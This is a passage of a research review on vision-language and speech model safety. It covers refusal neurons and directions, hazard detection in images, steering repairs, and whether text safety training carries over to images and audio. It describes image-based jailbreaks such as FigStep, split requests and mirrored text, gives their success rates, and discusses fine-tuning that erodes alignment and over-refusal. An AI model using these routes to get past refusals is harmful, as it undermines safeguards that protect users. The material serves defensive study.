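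This complicates the argument about mismatched hidden states. Images shift the decision for reasons unrelated to their content, but towards refusal in more settings than away from it. So a general push away from refusal can't explain why models miss hazards in pictures. Opposite shifts may also partly cancel in averages over many models, which could be why blank and nature images made so little difference in MMJailBench.

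### Written words and depicted hazards

A harmful image can contain a written request or just show a dangerous scene. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, compared the two in ten models, using 472 harmful requests that at least eight of the models refused as plain text. They typed each request, wrote it in an image, or replaced it with a picture of the hazard. Each image came with a neutral typed question asking for the steps to carry out the activity shown. The table gives refusal rates for seven of the models.

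| Model | Typed request | Rendered text | Depicted hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 95.1% | 89.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 89.2% | 57.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 93.9% | 50.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 61.7% | 10.4% |

All ten models refused more often when an image contained the request as text than when it depicted the hazard. InternVL3.5-8B refused requests rendered as text almost as often as typed ones, so its weakness was mostly with scenes and objects. The last four models in the table show the same gap even though their developers describe them as natively multimodal, so attaching vision to a finished language model can't be the whole cause.

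Li and colleagues suggest that reading the words in an image reactivates the refusal mechanism for text. This fits the earlier evidence that models use some of the same processing for written and typed words. However, some of the gap probably arises because a written request states its harmful goal, while the model has to infer from a photograph what activity the user means.

Li and colleagues concluded from the full set of tests that whether a model refuses depends mainly on the typed request, not the image. Zhang, Feng and colleagues call this incorrect, based on their blank-image results. The choice of requests explains much of the disagreement. Li and colleagues kept only requests that nearly every model refuses, so a small change in the refusal threshold makes little difference. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a blank image raised refusals of these requests only from 97.0% to 98.5%. For the harmless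 but risky-sounding requests in the other study, it raised refusals from 50.3% to 77.6%. The presence of an image therefore matters much more in borderline cases than in clear ones, which the typed request largely decides.

Li and colleagues also searched for individual neurons that cause refusal. A neuron here is a single number that the model computes at one layer. They first looked for neurons whose activity differed between harmful requests that the model refused and safe requests that it answered. They then replaced each candidate's activity with its average on safe requests and measured whether the model became less likely to begin a refusal. Because other neurons can take over when one is switched off, the researchers ran the search three times, keeping the neurons from earlier rounds switched off.

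Researchers found 48 to 130 neurons per model linked to refusing typed requests, less than 0.01% of the total. Switching them off cut refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points on requests like those used in the search, and by 2 to 21 points on a different set of requests. For harmful images paired with a neutral question, they found only 0 to 9 neurons per model. Switching those off reduced refusals on similar images but had little consistent effect on images from other sources.

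When the researchers switched off the neurons that control refusals of text, refusals of hazards shown in images also fell, by 20 points on average. At least some image refusals therefore depend on these neurons.

These results have two limits. In some models, switching off the text neurons mainly removed stock phrases such as "I cannot", and the models still refused using different wording. One dataset supplied 82.5% of the harmful images in the neuron search, so the search could have missed neurons that respond to other kinds of hazard.

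### Whether the model sees the hazard

A model can't refuse because of a hazard that it doesn't notice. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, tested this with 60 pairs of images. The images in each pair differed only in a small region that, in one of them, made the user's request dangerous, such as a red traffic light or a crack in a helmet. The model had to say whether the image and the request were safe together. In a separate run, it answered a question about the hazard itself, such as whether the light was red.

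Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B judged dangerous images safe a total of 78 times. In 61 of those cases, they correctly answered a question about the hazard. Among newer models, Gemma-4-26B did the same in 25 of 32 cases and Muse-Glimmer-30B in 22 of 24.

In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found a larger role for unnoticed hazards. In their pilot test, 98.3% of responses were safe when the text stated the harmful intent, but only 53.3% were safe when the text was harmless and the picture revealed the danger. In 37% of the 200 Qwen3-VL-8B failures they examined, the reply ignored the hazard in the picture. In the other 63%, the model responded to the hazard but missed what it meant for safety. For example, it identified an object as a firearm and then gave general advice on replacing its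 parts.

Asking a model directly about a hazard probably overestimates how often it recognises the hazard while judging safety, because the question draws attention to it. Checking whether the reply mentions the hazard probably gives an underestimate, since the model may recognise it and leave it out. In both studies, though, most failures happened after the model had recognised the hazard.

### How a visible hazard gets lost

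Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used activation patching to follow the hazard through the model. They copied hidden states from the run with the safe image into the run with the dangerous one and measured how much of the safe verdict returned:

R = (P_patched − P_unsafe) / (P_safe − P_unsafe)

P_safe and P_unsafe are the model's probabilities of answering "safe" for the two original inputs, and P_patched is the probability after copying. A value of 0 means that the copied states made no difference, and 1 means that they fully restored the safe verdict. Using the pairs that each model had judged correctly, they found three stages:

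1. In the early layers, the visual tokens of the changed region carried the information. Copying them gave an average R of 0.34 to 0.57, against at most 0.02 for the same number of random visual tokens.
2. In the middle layers, the information moved to the text after the image, which includes the user's request. Copying the hidden states for this text gave an R of up to 0.59 to 0.94, although the words were identical in both runs.
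3. At a certain layer, which they call the handoff layer, the information reached the last input position, from which the model starts its answer. From there on, copying that one hidden state gave an R of 0.91 to 0.96.

The handoff came at layer 44 of 64, layer 18 of 28 and layer 26 of 48 in the three models. It differed by at most one layer when the pairs differed by one word of the request instead of part of the image.

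The final position hardly used the image directly. When the researchers stopped it from attending to any visual token, at least 92% of the difference between the safe and unsafe verdicts remained. When they instead stopped the text after the image from attending to the visual tokens, only 24% to 56% remained. Information about the hazard therefore reaches the verdict largely through that text.

When the model missed a hazard while judging safety, information about it was mostly lost between the image and the text after it. The hidden states of the changed image region responded to the hazard as strongly as in the cases the model judged correctly. The hidden states of the text after the image responded only 9% to 20% as strongly when the model was judging safety, but 75% to 85% as strongly when it answered a direct question about the hazard.

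Their repair strengthens this connection. It estimates how far each visual token would push the following text towards an "unsafe" verdict, then multiplies that text's attention weights for the top tenth of the tokens by 32. It recovered 32 of 59 hazards that the models had detected but not flagged as unsafe, while the best alternative recovered 18. (The 59 exclude two of the 61 cases, in which the model had also misjudged the safe image.) The models judged 93 of 180 image pairs correctly, up from 66, so the repair did more than make them call everything unsafe. On another benchmark, with no further adjustment, the three models' combined total rose from 370 to 614 out of 1,800 pairs, which means they still failed on about two-thirds.

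Xiao and colleagues also blame weak attention to hazards, but their measurements for this are less convincing. In the layers where adding a refusal direction had the most effect, harmful words received 16.23% of the attention given to text, while visual tokens with harmful content received 2.98% of the attention given to the image. But an image can have hundreds of tokens, and a small object covers few of them, so we would expect a low share even if attention were spread evenly.

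Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the changed region's share of attention by its share of the visual tokens, so that 1 means no preference. The median for hazards the three models missed was 0.54, 1.26 and 0.57, against 1.00, 2.20 and 0.75 for hazards they judged correctly. The models attended less to the hazards they missed, but the difference is far smaller than the one between 16.23% and 2.98%.

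For their own repair, Xiao and colleagues averaged the model's hidden states for harmful typed requests that it refuses and subtracted the average for harmful image requests that it answers. Adding the resulting direction at most layers made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. Adding it just before the layers that control refusal raised refusals of harmful image requests much more than refusals of harmless ones. They chose a direction from this region and refined it to keep its effect on harmful inputs and reduce its effect on harmless ones. The repair does not change the model's weights.

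For Qwen3-VL-8B, unsafe replies fell from 46.7% to 19.8% on SIUO, a benchmark where the text and the image are each harmless alone. The share of replies that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the model wasn't simply refusing more. On a harder set that pairs harmless texts with unsafe images, attacks still succeeded 64.5% of the time, down from 92.5%. The reported fall from 34.1% to 1.5% on VLSBench is weaker evidence, because the direction was trained partly on 300 samples from that benchmark. The harmless training examples also came from a benchmark that the paper uses to show that the model kept its general ability.

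Excessive refusals also show that a model can use what is in a picture and still give a reply that doesn't reflect it. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) studied refusals based on uncertainty rather than harm. They told three models to decline whenever an answer was uncertain or the image did not clearly support it. The models then declined many questions about ordinary photographs that they had answered without the instruction. Even when a model declined, corrupting the picture changed the score of the first word, so the output still depended on the image. Suppressing the hidden-state direction associated with declining brought the answers back.

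### Diffuse detection and a single verdict

Two of these studies seem to contradict each other. Li and colleagues describe visual safety as diffuse and estimate that it needs at least 50 directions, against about five for text. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found that a single direction controls the verdict at the handoff layer. A direction computed from pairs of images also changed verdicts on pairs that differed in one word, and vice versa. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.92 in all three models. Removing the direction around the handoff layer left at most 28% of the difference between safe and unsafe verdicts.

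The estimate of 50 directions is less well supported than it looks. Li and colleagues found the directions that best separate harmful from safe inputs at one layer, removed them and counted how many refusals disappeared. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they also removed random directions for comparison. The table shows the change in refusal rate in percentage points.

| Directions removed | Text, chosen | Text, random | Images, chosen | Images, random |
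|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 10 | −6 | −1 | −40 | −13 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

Refusals of images fell by 28 points more with 50 directions than with random ones, and by 25 points more with one direction, so a single direction produced nearly all of the effect beyond chance. In three Qwen3-VL models, the effect on images grew by 9 to 35 points between 5 and 50 directions, but without random directions for comparison, it is hard to say how much of that growth was specific to safety.

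The five directions for text may not contain the whole refusal mechanism. The effect of removing directions stopped growing at five, but it was small. Removing even 100 lowered refusals of typed requests by only 7 points, whereas Arditi and colleagues nearly eliminated refusal by removing one direction at every layer.

The neuron counts are better evidence that visual safety is diffuse, but they are also compatible with a single direction. A direction combines all the numbers in a hidden state, often thousands, and each can contribute so little that switching off any one neuron makes no measurable difference. Li and colleagues use "diffuse" to mean that visual safety isn't concentrated in a few neurons, and they say this doesn't mean it is absent.

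The studies also tested different behaviour. Li and colleagues let models reply freely to a neutral question about images from 21 categories of harm. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no judgement of safety and computed their direction only from pairs that the model had judged correctly. Asking for a single judgement might itself cause a model to collect the evidence along one direction.

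A red traffic light, a cracked helmet and a weapon look nothing alike, so a model presumably recognises them from many different features. The most plausible way to reconcile the findings is that this information, if the model uses it, then reaches a decision point shared with text. This would explain why switching off text neurons lowers refusals of depicted hazards, and why a boundary computed from typed requests still works for images.

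The three explanations fit together. If the model doesn't detect a hazard, it produces no warning signal. If it detects the hazard but this barely affects how it processes the text after the image, the signal fades. In both cases the hidden states don't reach the refusal boundary, which is the mismatch that Zhang, Li and colleagues measured. On this view, the mismatch is often the result of an earlier failure rather than a separate cause.

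Some evidence suggests that the verdict direction matters outside yes-or-no judgements. When Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues pushed models along it during ordinary replies, the share of replies containing a safety warning rose from 42–53% to 60–82%, compared with 46–48% for random directions. But a warning isn't always a refusal, and adding a direction doesn't show that models normally rely on it. A better test would be to remove the direction while models reply freely to depicted hazards and see whether they stop refusing.

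### What safety training covered

This doesn't explain why models learn to refuse more reliably when a hazard appears in text than when it appears in a picture. *Why does weak-OOD help?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2025) suggests that pretraining on huge numbers of images teaches models to understand many inputs that their much narrower safety training never covered. A model could have learned from millions of captions to recognise a weapon in a photograph, but have seen few examples in which such a photograph was a reason to refuse.

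The blank-image results offer some support for the idea that training matters more than anything inherent in images. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking differ mainly in how their developer trained them after pretraining. With text alone, they refused the harmless requests that sound risky about equally often, at 50.3% and 50.8%. Adding a blank image made the Instruct model refuse them much more often and the Thinking model much less often.

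Two LLaVA-1.5-7B models, called Clean and Mixed, show the same reversal. Clean was trained without dedicated safety examples that included images, and adding a blank image lowered its refusals of harmful requests from 61.8% to 29.3%. Mixed was trained partly on such examples, and the same image raised its refusals of harmful requests from 87.2% to 95.4%. The image also raised Mixed's refusals of harmless requests from 56.8% to 71.9%, so the model seems to have learned, in part, to treat the presence of an image as a reason to refuse.

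## Does safety training on text carry over to images?

Training on images changes how a model responds to them, as the two LLaVA models show. But developers have much more safety data in text than in images. They would save a lot of work if they could rely on safety transfer, where a model that learned to behave safely in one modality also does so in another without training there.

### How the gap has moved

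FigStep, a jailbreak first released in 2023, presents harmful requests as images of text. In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025) reported an average attack success rate of 82.5% on six open vision-language models. They attributed this to a lack of safety alignment for visual embeddings. Sansoterra and colleagues ran FigStep on Qwen3-VL-8B in 2026 and measured a success rate of 4.2%.

The gap has narrowed, but by less than it appears from these two figures. Sansoterra and colleagues used a judge that scores replies from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and they counted an attack as successful only if the reply scored 5. In a repeat run, 3.8% of the replies scored 5 and another 23.8% scored 4. *SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a different judge and gave the same model a safety score of 84.4 out of 100 on FigStep.

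Progress has also been uneven across models. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, rendered 313 harmful requests as images in the FigStep style. The attack success rate was 0% for GPT-4o, 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 13% for the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B, 29% for Gemma-3-4B and 73% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking.

A low score on FigStep doesn't show that text training transferred, because developers have known about the attack since 2023 and could have trained on similar images. It also doesn't show that other image attacks fail. On Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, the coded requests of Azulay and colleagues succeeded 40.9% of the time as images and 10.7% as text.

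It is also hard to tell how much of such a gap comes from modality because, as Chen, Dawoud and colleagues warn, published attacks change several properties of an image at once. In their control test, GPT-4o complied with 1.3% of harmful requests typed alone, 0.0% with a harmless, unrelated picture attached, and 28.4% with a composite attack image, so the mere presence of an image did not cause the failures.

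To isolate the effect of modality, researchers have to change only the form of the input and keep the request, its difficulty and the training method the same. Few studies do this. *Text2VLM* (2025) converted text-only safety tests into versions that combine text with images, and found that LLaVA and VILA models refused the converted requests less often. The harmful content was the same, but the converted requests may also have been harder to understand.

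### Unlearning harmful answers in text

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, tested whether training on text alone could protect a vision-language model. They took LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, froze the image encoder and the projector, and changed only the language model. Their method, textual unlearning, minimises

L = −0.5 L_harm + L_refuse + L_keep

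L_harm is the ordinary training loss on a harmful answer, so the minus sign makes that answer less likely. L_refuse is the loss on a refusal of the same request. L_keep is the KL divergence between the original and new models' outputs on ordinary questions, which discourages other changes. The training data contained only typed text.

Like an output filter, the penalty in text safety training targets the harmful answer, which is text whether the request came as words or as a picture. The training might therefore work for any kind of input.

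For comparison, the researchers trained other copies on images paired with text, using either unlearning or supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to refuse but does not penalize the harmful answer. The table shows how often the guard model Llama Guard classified replies to two sets of image jailbreaks as unsafe.

| Training | LLaVA-1.5, Jailbreak in Pieces | LLaVA-1.5, miniJailBreakV | LLaVA-1.6, Jailbreak in Pieces | LLaVA-1.6, miniJailBreakV |
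|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 37.5% | 54.9% | 40.7% |
| Unlearning, text | 7.5% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Unlearning, FigStep images | 28.5% | 21.0% | 26.8% | 20.0% |
| Fine-tuning, FigStep images | 61.1% | 38.2% | 53.3% | 39.2% |
| Fine-tuning, JailBreakV images | 7.9% | 6.8% | 4.9% | 5.3% |

Text-only unlearning beat unlearning on images, and took 2.2 hours instead of 14.7 for LLaVA-1.5. Accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures barely changed.

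Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that the range of harms in the training data matters more than its modality. The last two rows of the table give the best evidence for the first half of that claim. Both use fine-tuning on images, but FigStep contains only rendered text, while JailBreakV draws on eight sources. With the broader set, the rate for LLaVA-1.5 on Jailbreak in Pieces fell to 7.9%, compared with 61.1% for FigStep. (The results on miniJailBreakV are less telling, because those test items come from the same collection as the JailBreakV training data, although the two don't overlap.)

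The comparison between text and images is weaker. The text set covered many more kinds of harm than FigStep, so the two sets differed in content as well as modality. A fair test would use the same requests for unlearning, once as text and once as images. The results show that text training can greatly reduce the success of image jailbreaks, at least in these older models, but they don't rule out an added benefit from image data.

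The results also don't show whether the model over-refuses, meaning that it rejects harmless requests because they look dangerous. The researchers checked usefulness on factual questions and ordinary questions about pictures. Neither set was designed to look dangerous, so a model that had learned to refuse anything alarming could have passed both.

### Steering images with a direction from text

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* tests transfer without any retraining. Its researchers computed a refusal direction r̂ from typed harmful and harmless requests, as Arditi and colleagues had done, and used it to steer the model when the input was an image. For a hidden state h, their first version was

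h′ = h + α (h · r̂) r̂

where α sets the strength. If h already points towards refusal, this pushes it further that way. If it points away from refusal, the push is towards compliance.

In most layers, steering raised refusals of unsafe images more than refusals of safe ones, so the direction does carry over. But it also made models refuse many safe images. With steering at one layer, Gemma 3 refused 96.4% of them. Hidden states for images tended to point towards refusal whatever the image showed, so the first version of steering amplified this general effect along with any sign of danger.

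They corrected for this by re-centring the hidden states. The method, called MARS, has four steps:

1. Give the model randomly coloured images, which have no meaningful content, and average the hidden states to get μ.
2. For a new input, subtract μ from the hidden state, leaving h − μ.
3. Measure how far the result points towards refusal: (h − μ) · r̂.
4. If this is positive, move the original hidden state towards refusal. Otherwise, leave it alone.

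The size of the move, ρ, is the distance from the re-centred state to the nearer of two averages, one for typed requests that the model accepts and one for those it refuses. In effect,

h′ = h + ρ r̂ if (h − μ) · r̂ > 0, and h′ = h otherwise

The method uses text to choose one layer to steer and needs no harmful images. The researchers tested it by asking models to caption safe and unsafe images, and by pairing harmless typed prompts with unsafe videos. The table gives refusal rates before and after steering.

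| Model | Safe images | Unsafe images | Unsafe videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% → 1.3% | 18.2% → 43.3% | not reported |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1% → 7.3% | 0.2% → 68.1% | 28.8% → 69.2% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.5% → 10.3% | 11.2% → 70.4% | 4.7% → 11.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1% → 2.2% | 14.2% → 78.5% | 28.8% → 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1% → 0.6% | 22.9% → 51.1% | 26.2% → 78.2% |

Re-centring was essential for some models. Without it, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images and InternVL3.5 refused 63.9%, though Gemma 3 refused only 4.0%.

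The method barely helped InternVL3.5 with videos, and it cut Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMMU, a general test of multimodal knowledge, from 50.8% to 38.2%. The other four models kept their MMMU scores. The captioning test has the same flaw as Xu and colleagues' test, because it counts any refusal to describe an unsafe image as a success.

Like the earlier experiments with safety neurons and text-guided alignment, these results show that a safety signal from text can work on images and video. But the models made little use of that signal before steering. All five had a refusal direction for text, yet none refused more than 22.9% of the unsafe images.

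### Training on the same conflicts as text and as images

Sansoterra and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of the training data's modality. They started with 7,192 typed examples, each containing a user request and a system instruction, such as to answer in exactly three paragraphs. The two were compatible in half of the examples and conflicted in the rest. A simple program could check whether the model had followed the right instruction.

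They made a second training set by rendering every user request as black text in an image, and left the system instruction, the correct behaviour and the checking program unchanged. A third set, also of 7,192 examples, was half text and half images. They then trained separate copies of Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B on each set with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for obeying the system instruction when it conflicted with the user's request, and for obeying the user otherwise.

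None of the training examples concerned safety, so to resist jailbreaks, the models had to apply what they learned from conflicts over formatting to conflicts over harmful requests. This was true of all three training sets, so it doesn't bias the comparison between them.

The researchers tested the models on FigStep, on requests split between an image and typed text, and on a version of the split requests with mirrored text. Every model except the original also received a system prompt telling it to treat instructions in images as part of the user's input and to refuse harmful requests. These are the attack success rates for the 4B model:

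| Qwen3-VL-4B | FigStep | Split request | Mirrored text | Mirrored text not decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.0% | 29.0% | 11.2% | 3.6% |
| System prompt only | 13.8% | 27.0% | 21.6% | 1.0% |
| Trained on text | 9.8% | 11.2% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Trained on images | 8.5% | 7.4% | 9.8% | 2.2% |
| Trained on both | 0.0% | 5.4% | 8.1% | 1.0% |

Text training produced most of the improvement on split requests. Image training did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Mixed training was significantly better than text training.

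On mirrored text, by contrast, text training made the model significantly more vulnerable than the system prompt alone did, while image and mixed training more than halved the success rate. The test is the same within each column, so comparing rows isolates the effect of the training modality. Comparisons across columns don't isolate it because mirrored text also requires an extra decoding step.

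The FigStep column is harder to interpret. Text and image training gave nearly equal results, and of the three types of training, only mixed training reached zero. But a model trained on images with no conflicts also reached zero, so neither the modality nor the conflicts can fully explain the differences. Practice in following words in images was not enough to protect that model on the harder tests, where attacks succeeded 22.6% of the time with split requests and 24.2% with mirrored text.

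The larger model gave less tidy results:

| Qwen3-VL-8B | FigStep | Split request | Mirrored text | Mirrored text not decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.2% | 13.2% | 24.3% | 21.0% |
| System prompt only | 0.0% | 11.4% | 10.6% | 22.8% |
| Trained on text | 0.0% | 5.4% | 17.6% | 3.6% |
| Trained on images | 0.0% | 4.2% | 19.3% | 3.4% |
| Trained on both | 0.0% | 4.4% | 15.3% | 4.8% |

The system prompt alone reduced FigStep's success rate to zero. On split requests, all three kinds of training helped, with no significant difference between them. Mirrored-text attacks succeeded least often against the untrained model with the system prompt.

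This is partly because this model often failed to read mirrored text. The success rates for mirrored text leave out requests that a model didn't decode, so each row covers a different set of requests. But counting all 500 requests doesn't reverse the order. The rate was 8.2% with the system prompt alone, 17.0% after text training, 18.6% after image training and 14.6% after mixed training.

Better reading might explain some of the increase, as in the earlier examples of accidental safety. With the system prompt alone, the model decoded 386 requests and complied with 41. After text training, it decoded 482 and complied with 85. If better reading were the only change, the model would have had to comply with 44 of the 96 newly decoded requests, or 46%. That is much higher than its overall rate, so training probably weakened some refusals too.

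The scoring adds uncertainty. The judge's ratings matched the researchers' on 80 of the 100 replies they checked by hand, and it missed 12 of the 43 they considered unsafe. Counting only top scores also leaves out partial compliance. After mixed training, 4.4% of the 8B model's replies to split requests scored 5, but another 20.0% scored 4, down from 44.0% for the original model.

Training on images also carried over to text. On WildJailbreak, a set of typed jailbreaks, image training protected the 8B model as well as text training did and caused less over-refusal. The attack success rate fell from 31.0% with the system prompt to 12.9% after text training and 12.7% after image training. The model completed 77.6% of the test's harmless requests after text training and 82.8% after image training. On typed conflicts between instructions, image training produced a little over half of text training's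 improvement.

Text training had a similar side effect on pictures, making the model complete fewer harmless requests. On a benchmark of memes, the system prompt alone cut attack success to 0.4%, and the model completed 97.5% of harmless requests. Text training lowered that completion rate to 91.2%, while image training kept it at 97.4% and mixed training raised it to 99.0%. Some of what transfers from text may be a general tendency to refuse.

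This is good evidence that training on text partly transfers to requests written in images, and that adding images to the training can help with harder cases. But it comes from two sizes of one model family, and all the training images were clean, readable text. It also doesn't show whether a model trained on words will refuse to help with a hazard shown in a picture, and the earlier refusal rates suggest that this is the harder problem.

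### Safety fine-tuning on images

The direct alternative is to train on harmful images. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) introduced VLGuard, the first public safety dataset of its kind. Its training set has 977 harmful images and 1,023 safe ones. Each safe image comes with one harmless request and one harmful request, so the model has to pay attention to the words. Each harmful image comes with a single request and an answer that explains why the content is harmful.

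Fine-tuning on these roughly 3,000 examples cut the success rates of several attacks, often to nearly zero, with little or no loss of helpfulness. Rong and colleagues later found a much greater loss of helpfulness on newer models. They applied VLGuard and other methods to Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking and measured over-refusal with MOSSBench, the set of harmless inputs that look unsafe.

| Training | FigStep safety score | SIUO safety score | Harmless MOSSBench requests refused |
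|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1 | 89.9 | 27.0% |
| VLGuard | 96.3 | 90.4 | 98.3% |
| Think-in-Safety | 98.4 | 91.3 | 68.7% |
| SafeGRPO | 99.6 | 93.9 | 24.3% |

After VLGuard training, the model refused nearly everything in MOSSBench, but its score on SIUO, where the danger appears only when text and image are combined, rose by half a point. The model had apparently learned to react to alarming content much more than to work out what the text and image meant together.

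VLGuard's design may explain this. The dataset contains harmful requests about safe images, but no harmless requests about harmful images that the model should answer. A model could do well on the training data by refusing whenever it sees an alarming picture.

SafeGRPO, Rong and colleagues' own method, makes the model judge the combination explicitly. The model must label the image, the text and the two together as safe or unsafe, and then answer or refuse. Reinforcement learning gives it the reward

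R = F × (0.5 R_tag + 0.5 R_behaviour)

F is 1 if the reply has the required format and 0 otherwise. R_tag is 0 if the model mislabels the combination of image and text. Otherwise it is 0.5, plus 0.25 for a correct image label and 0.25 for a correct text label. R_behaviour is 1 if the model labels the combination correctly and then correctly refuses or answers. A model that needlessly refuses a harmless request therefore loses at least half of the available reward.

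This model was safer than the one trained on VLGuard and refused fewer harmless requests than the original. Some of its advantage on FigStep could come from familiarity, because the training data included 300 requests rendered as text. The improvement on SIUO is harder to explain that way. Over-refusal seems to depend heavily on the training examples and rewards, and isn't an unavoidable result of using images.

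### When the form of the answer changes

Safety training can also fail to carry over from one form of answer to another. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, studied grounding, in which a model answers by marking a point or drawing a box on an image. They built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. The two requests in each pair shared an image and a question, but one called for an answer in words and the other for a location.

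On one benchmark of direct harms, five models refused an average of 62.9% of requests for answers in words and 19.4% of requests for locations. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on different safety examples. The first two columns give its refusal rates on the same benchmark, and the last shows over-refusal.

| Safety examples in training | Harmful requests for words | Harmful requests for a location | Harmless MOSSBench requests |
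|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Words only | 86.5% | 1.8% | 27.3% |
| Locations only | 95.6% | 94.2% | 55.0% |
| Both | 92.9% | 96.5% | 24.7% |

After the model was trained to refuse in words, it refused to give locations less often, perhaps because the training also included ordinary tasks of finding objects. Training it to refuse to give locations did improve its refusals in words, but more than tripled over-refusal. Training on both kinds of refusal produced strong refusals with a smaller increase in over-refusal.

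Each pair keeps the image and the question the same, so this experiment isolates the form of the answer, as a good transfer test would isolate the form of the request. It suggests that weak transfer from text to images is partly an example of a broader problem in which models often learn to refuse only in situations that resemble their training.

### Erosion across modalities

Fine-tuning can also weaken safety, and the effect can carry over from one modality to another. Zong and colleagues compared vision-language models with the language models they were built from, giving both the same text requests without images. The requests came from XSTest, which has 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that sound risky. The last column gives d′, the blank-image study's measure of how well a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones, calculated from their figures.

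| Model | Unsafe questions refused | Safe questions refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 90.5% | 26.0% | 1.95 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, built on it | 73.5% | 8.8% | 1.98 |
| Vicuna-13B | 94.5% | 24.8% | 2.28 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, built on it | 90.0% | 14.8% | 2.33 |
| Llama 2 7B | 97.0% | 31.6% | 2.36 |
| MiniGPT-v2, built on it | 83.5% | 11.2% | 2.19 |

All three vision-language models had mainly become more willing to answer questions, both safe and unsafe. They refused fewer unsafe questions, which Zong and colleagues describe as the model forgetting its safety alignment, but they also refused far fewer safe ones. On these questions, d′, which measures how well a model tells unsafe from safe, hardly changed.

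One cause was harmful material in the new training data. Llama Guard flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's data, and the researchers retrained the model without them. The 7B version then refused 77.5% of the unsafe questions, up from 73.5% but still below Vicuna's 90.5%.

The experiment tests the models fairly, because each received the same typed questions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training on images. LLaVA's training data also included text-only conversations, and earlier research had found that fine-tuning on a small amount of text can also weaken safety. Without a version trained on a similar amount of text alone, the experiment can't show how much of the change came from images.

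In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B on 1,500 deliberately harmful examples, each pairing a photograph of a face with a question and a racially stereotyped answer. They then asked the model about unrelated subjects, either in text or with everyday photographs. A judge scored three replies to each question from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and the researchers kept the worst score.

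The experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and varied its rank, which sets the number of added weights. The original model scored 1.4 on questions with images. At rank 128, the average score was 70.7 on questions with images and 41.2 on questions in text. At rank 8, it was 39.1 with images and 1.2 in text.

The rank-128 result shows that harmful training on images with text can damage behaviour on text alone. The difference between the two scores is less informative, because the text and image tests used different questions. The test photographs may also have resembled the training data more than the text questions did, especially if the photographs contained people. Gulati and Raval didn't test whether harmful training on text damages behaviour on images.

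Even so, the rank-8 result is a warning against checking a fine-tuned vision-language model's safety only with typed questions. Typed questions would have revealed almost nothing wrong with a model that often gave harmful answers about ordinary photographs.

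## Does safety training on text carry over to speech?

Speech can be compared with text more closely than pictures can, because a speech synthesiser can read a typed safety test aloud without changing a word. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, an omni-model it released in 2024, and the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports "high text to audio transference of refusals". The model avoided unsafe replies in 95% of the typed tests and 93% of the spoken ones. It avoided over-refusal 81% of the time in text and 82% in speech, so it didn't stay safe by refusing everything it heard.

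In tests, GPT-4o's refusals worked about as well in speech as in text. OpenAI credits its safety training on text, but GPT-4o had post-training on audio too. For example, OpenAI taught it to refuse to identify people by their voices, and used a wide range of voices in training so that it would treat speakers alike. That training may have helped it refuse other spoken requests, so we can't tell how much of the result came from text training alone. The tests also used synthetic speech, which OpenAI warns may not capture real intonation, background noise or people talking over each other.

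### From large gaps to small ones

Open models from the same period did much worse. In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024) gave five models 350 harmful questions, five times each. The spoken questions came with a typed line asking for detailed steps. They also tested typed questions with and without an equivalent line. The table shows the share of attempts that produced a harmful reply.

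| Model | Typed question alone | Typed, with request for steps | Spoken, with request for steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 7.5% | 19.5% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.6% | 10.9% | 28.1% |
| SALMONN-7B | 24.0% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| SALMONN-13B | 38.9% | 62.6% | 68.8% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

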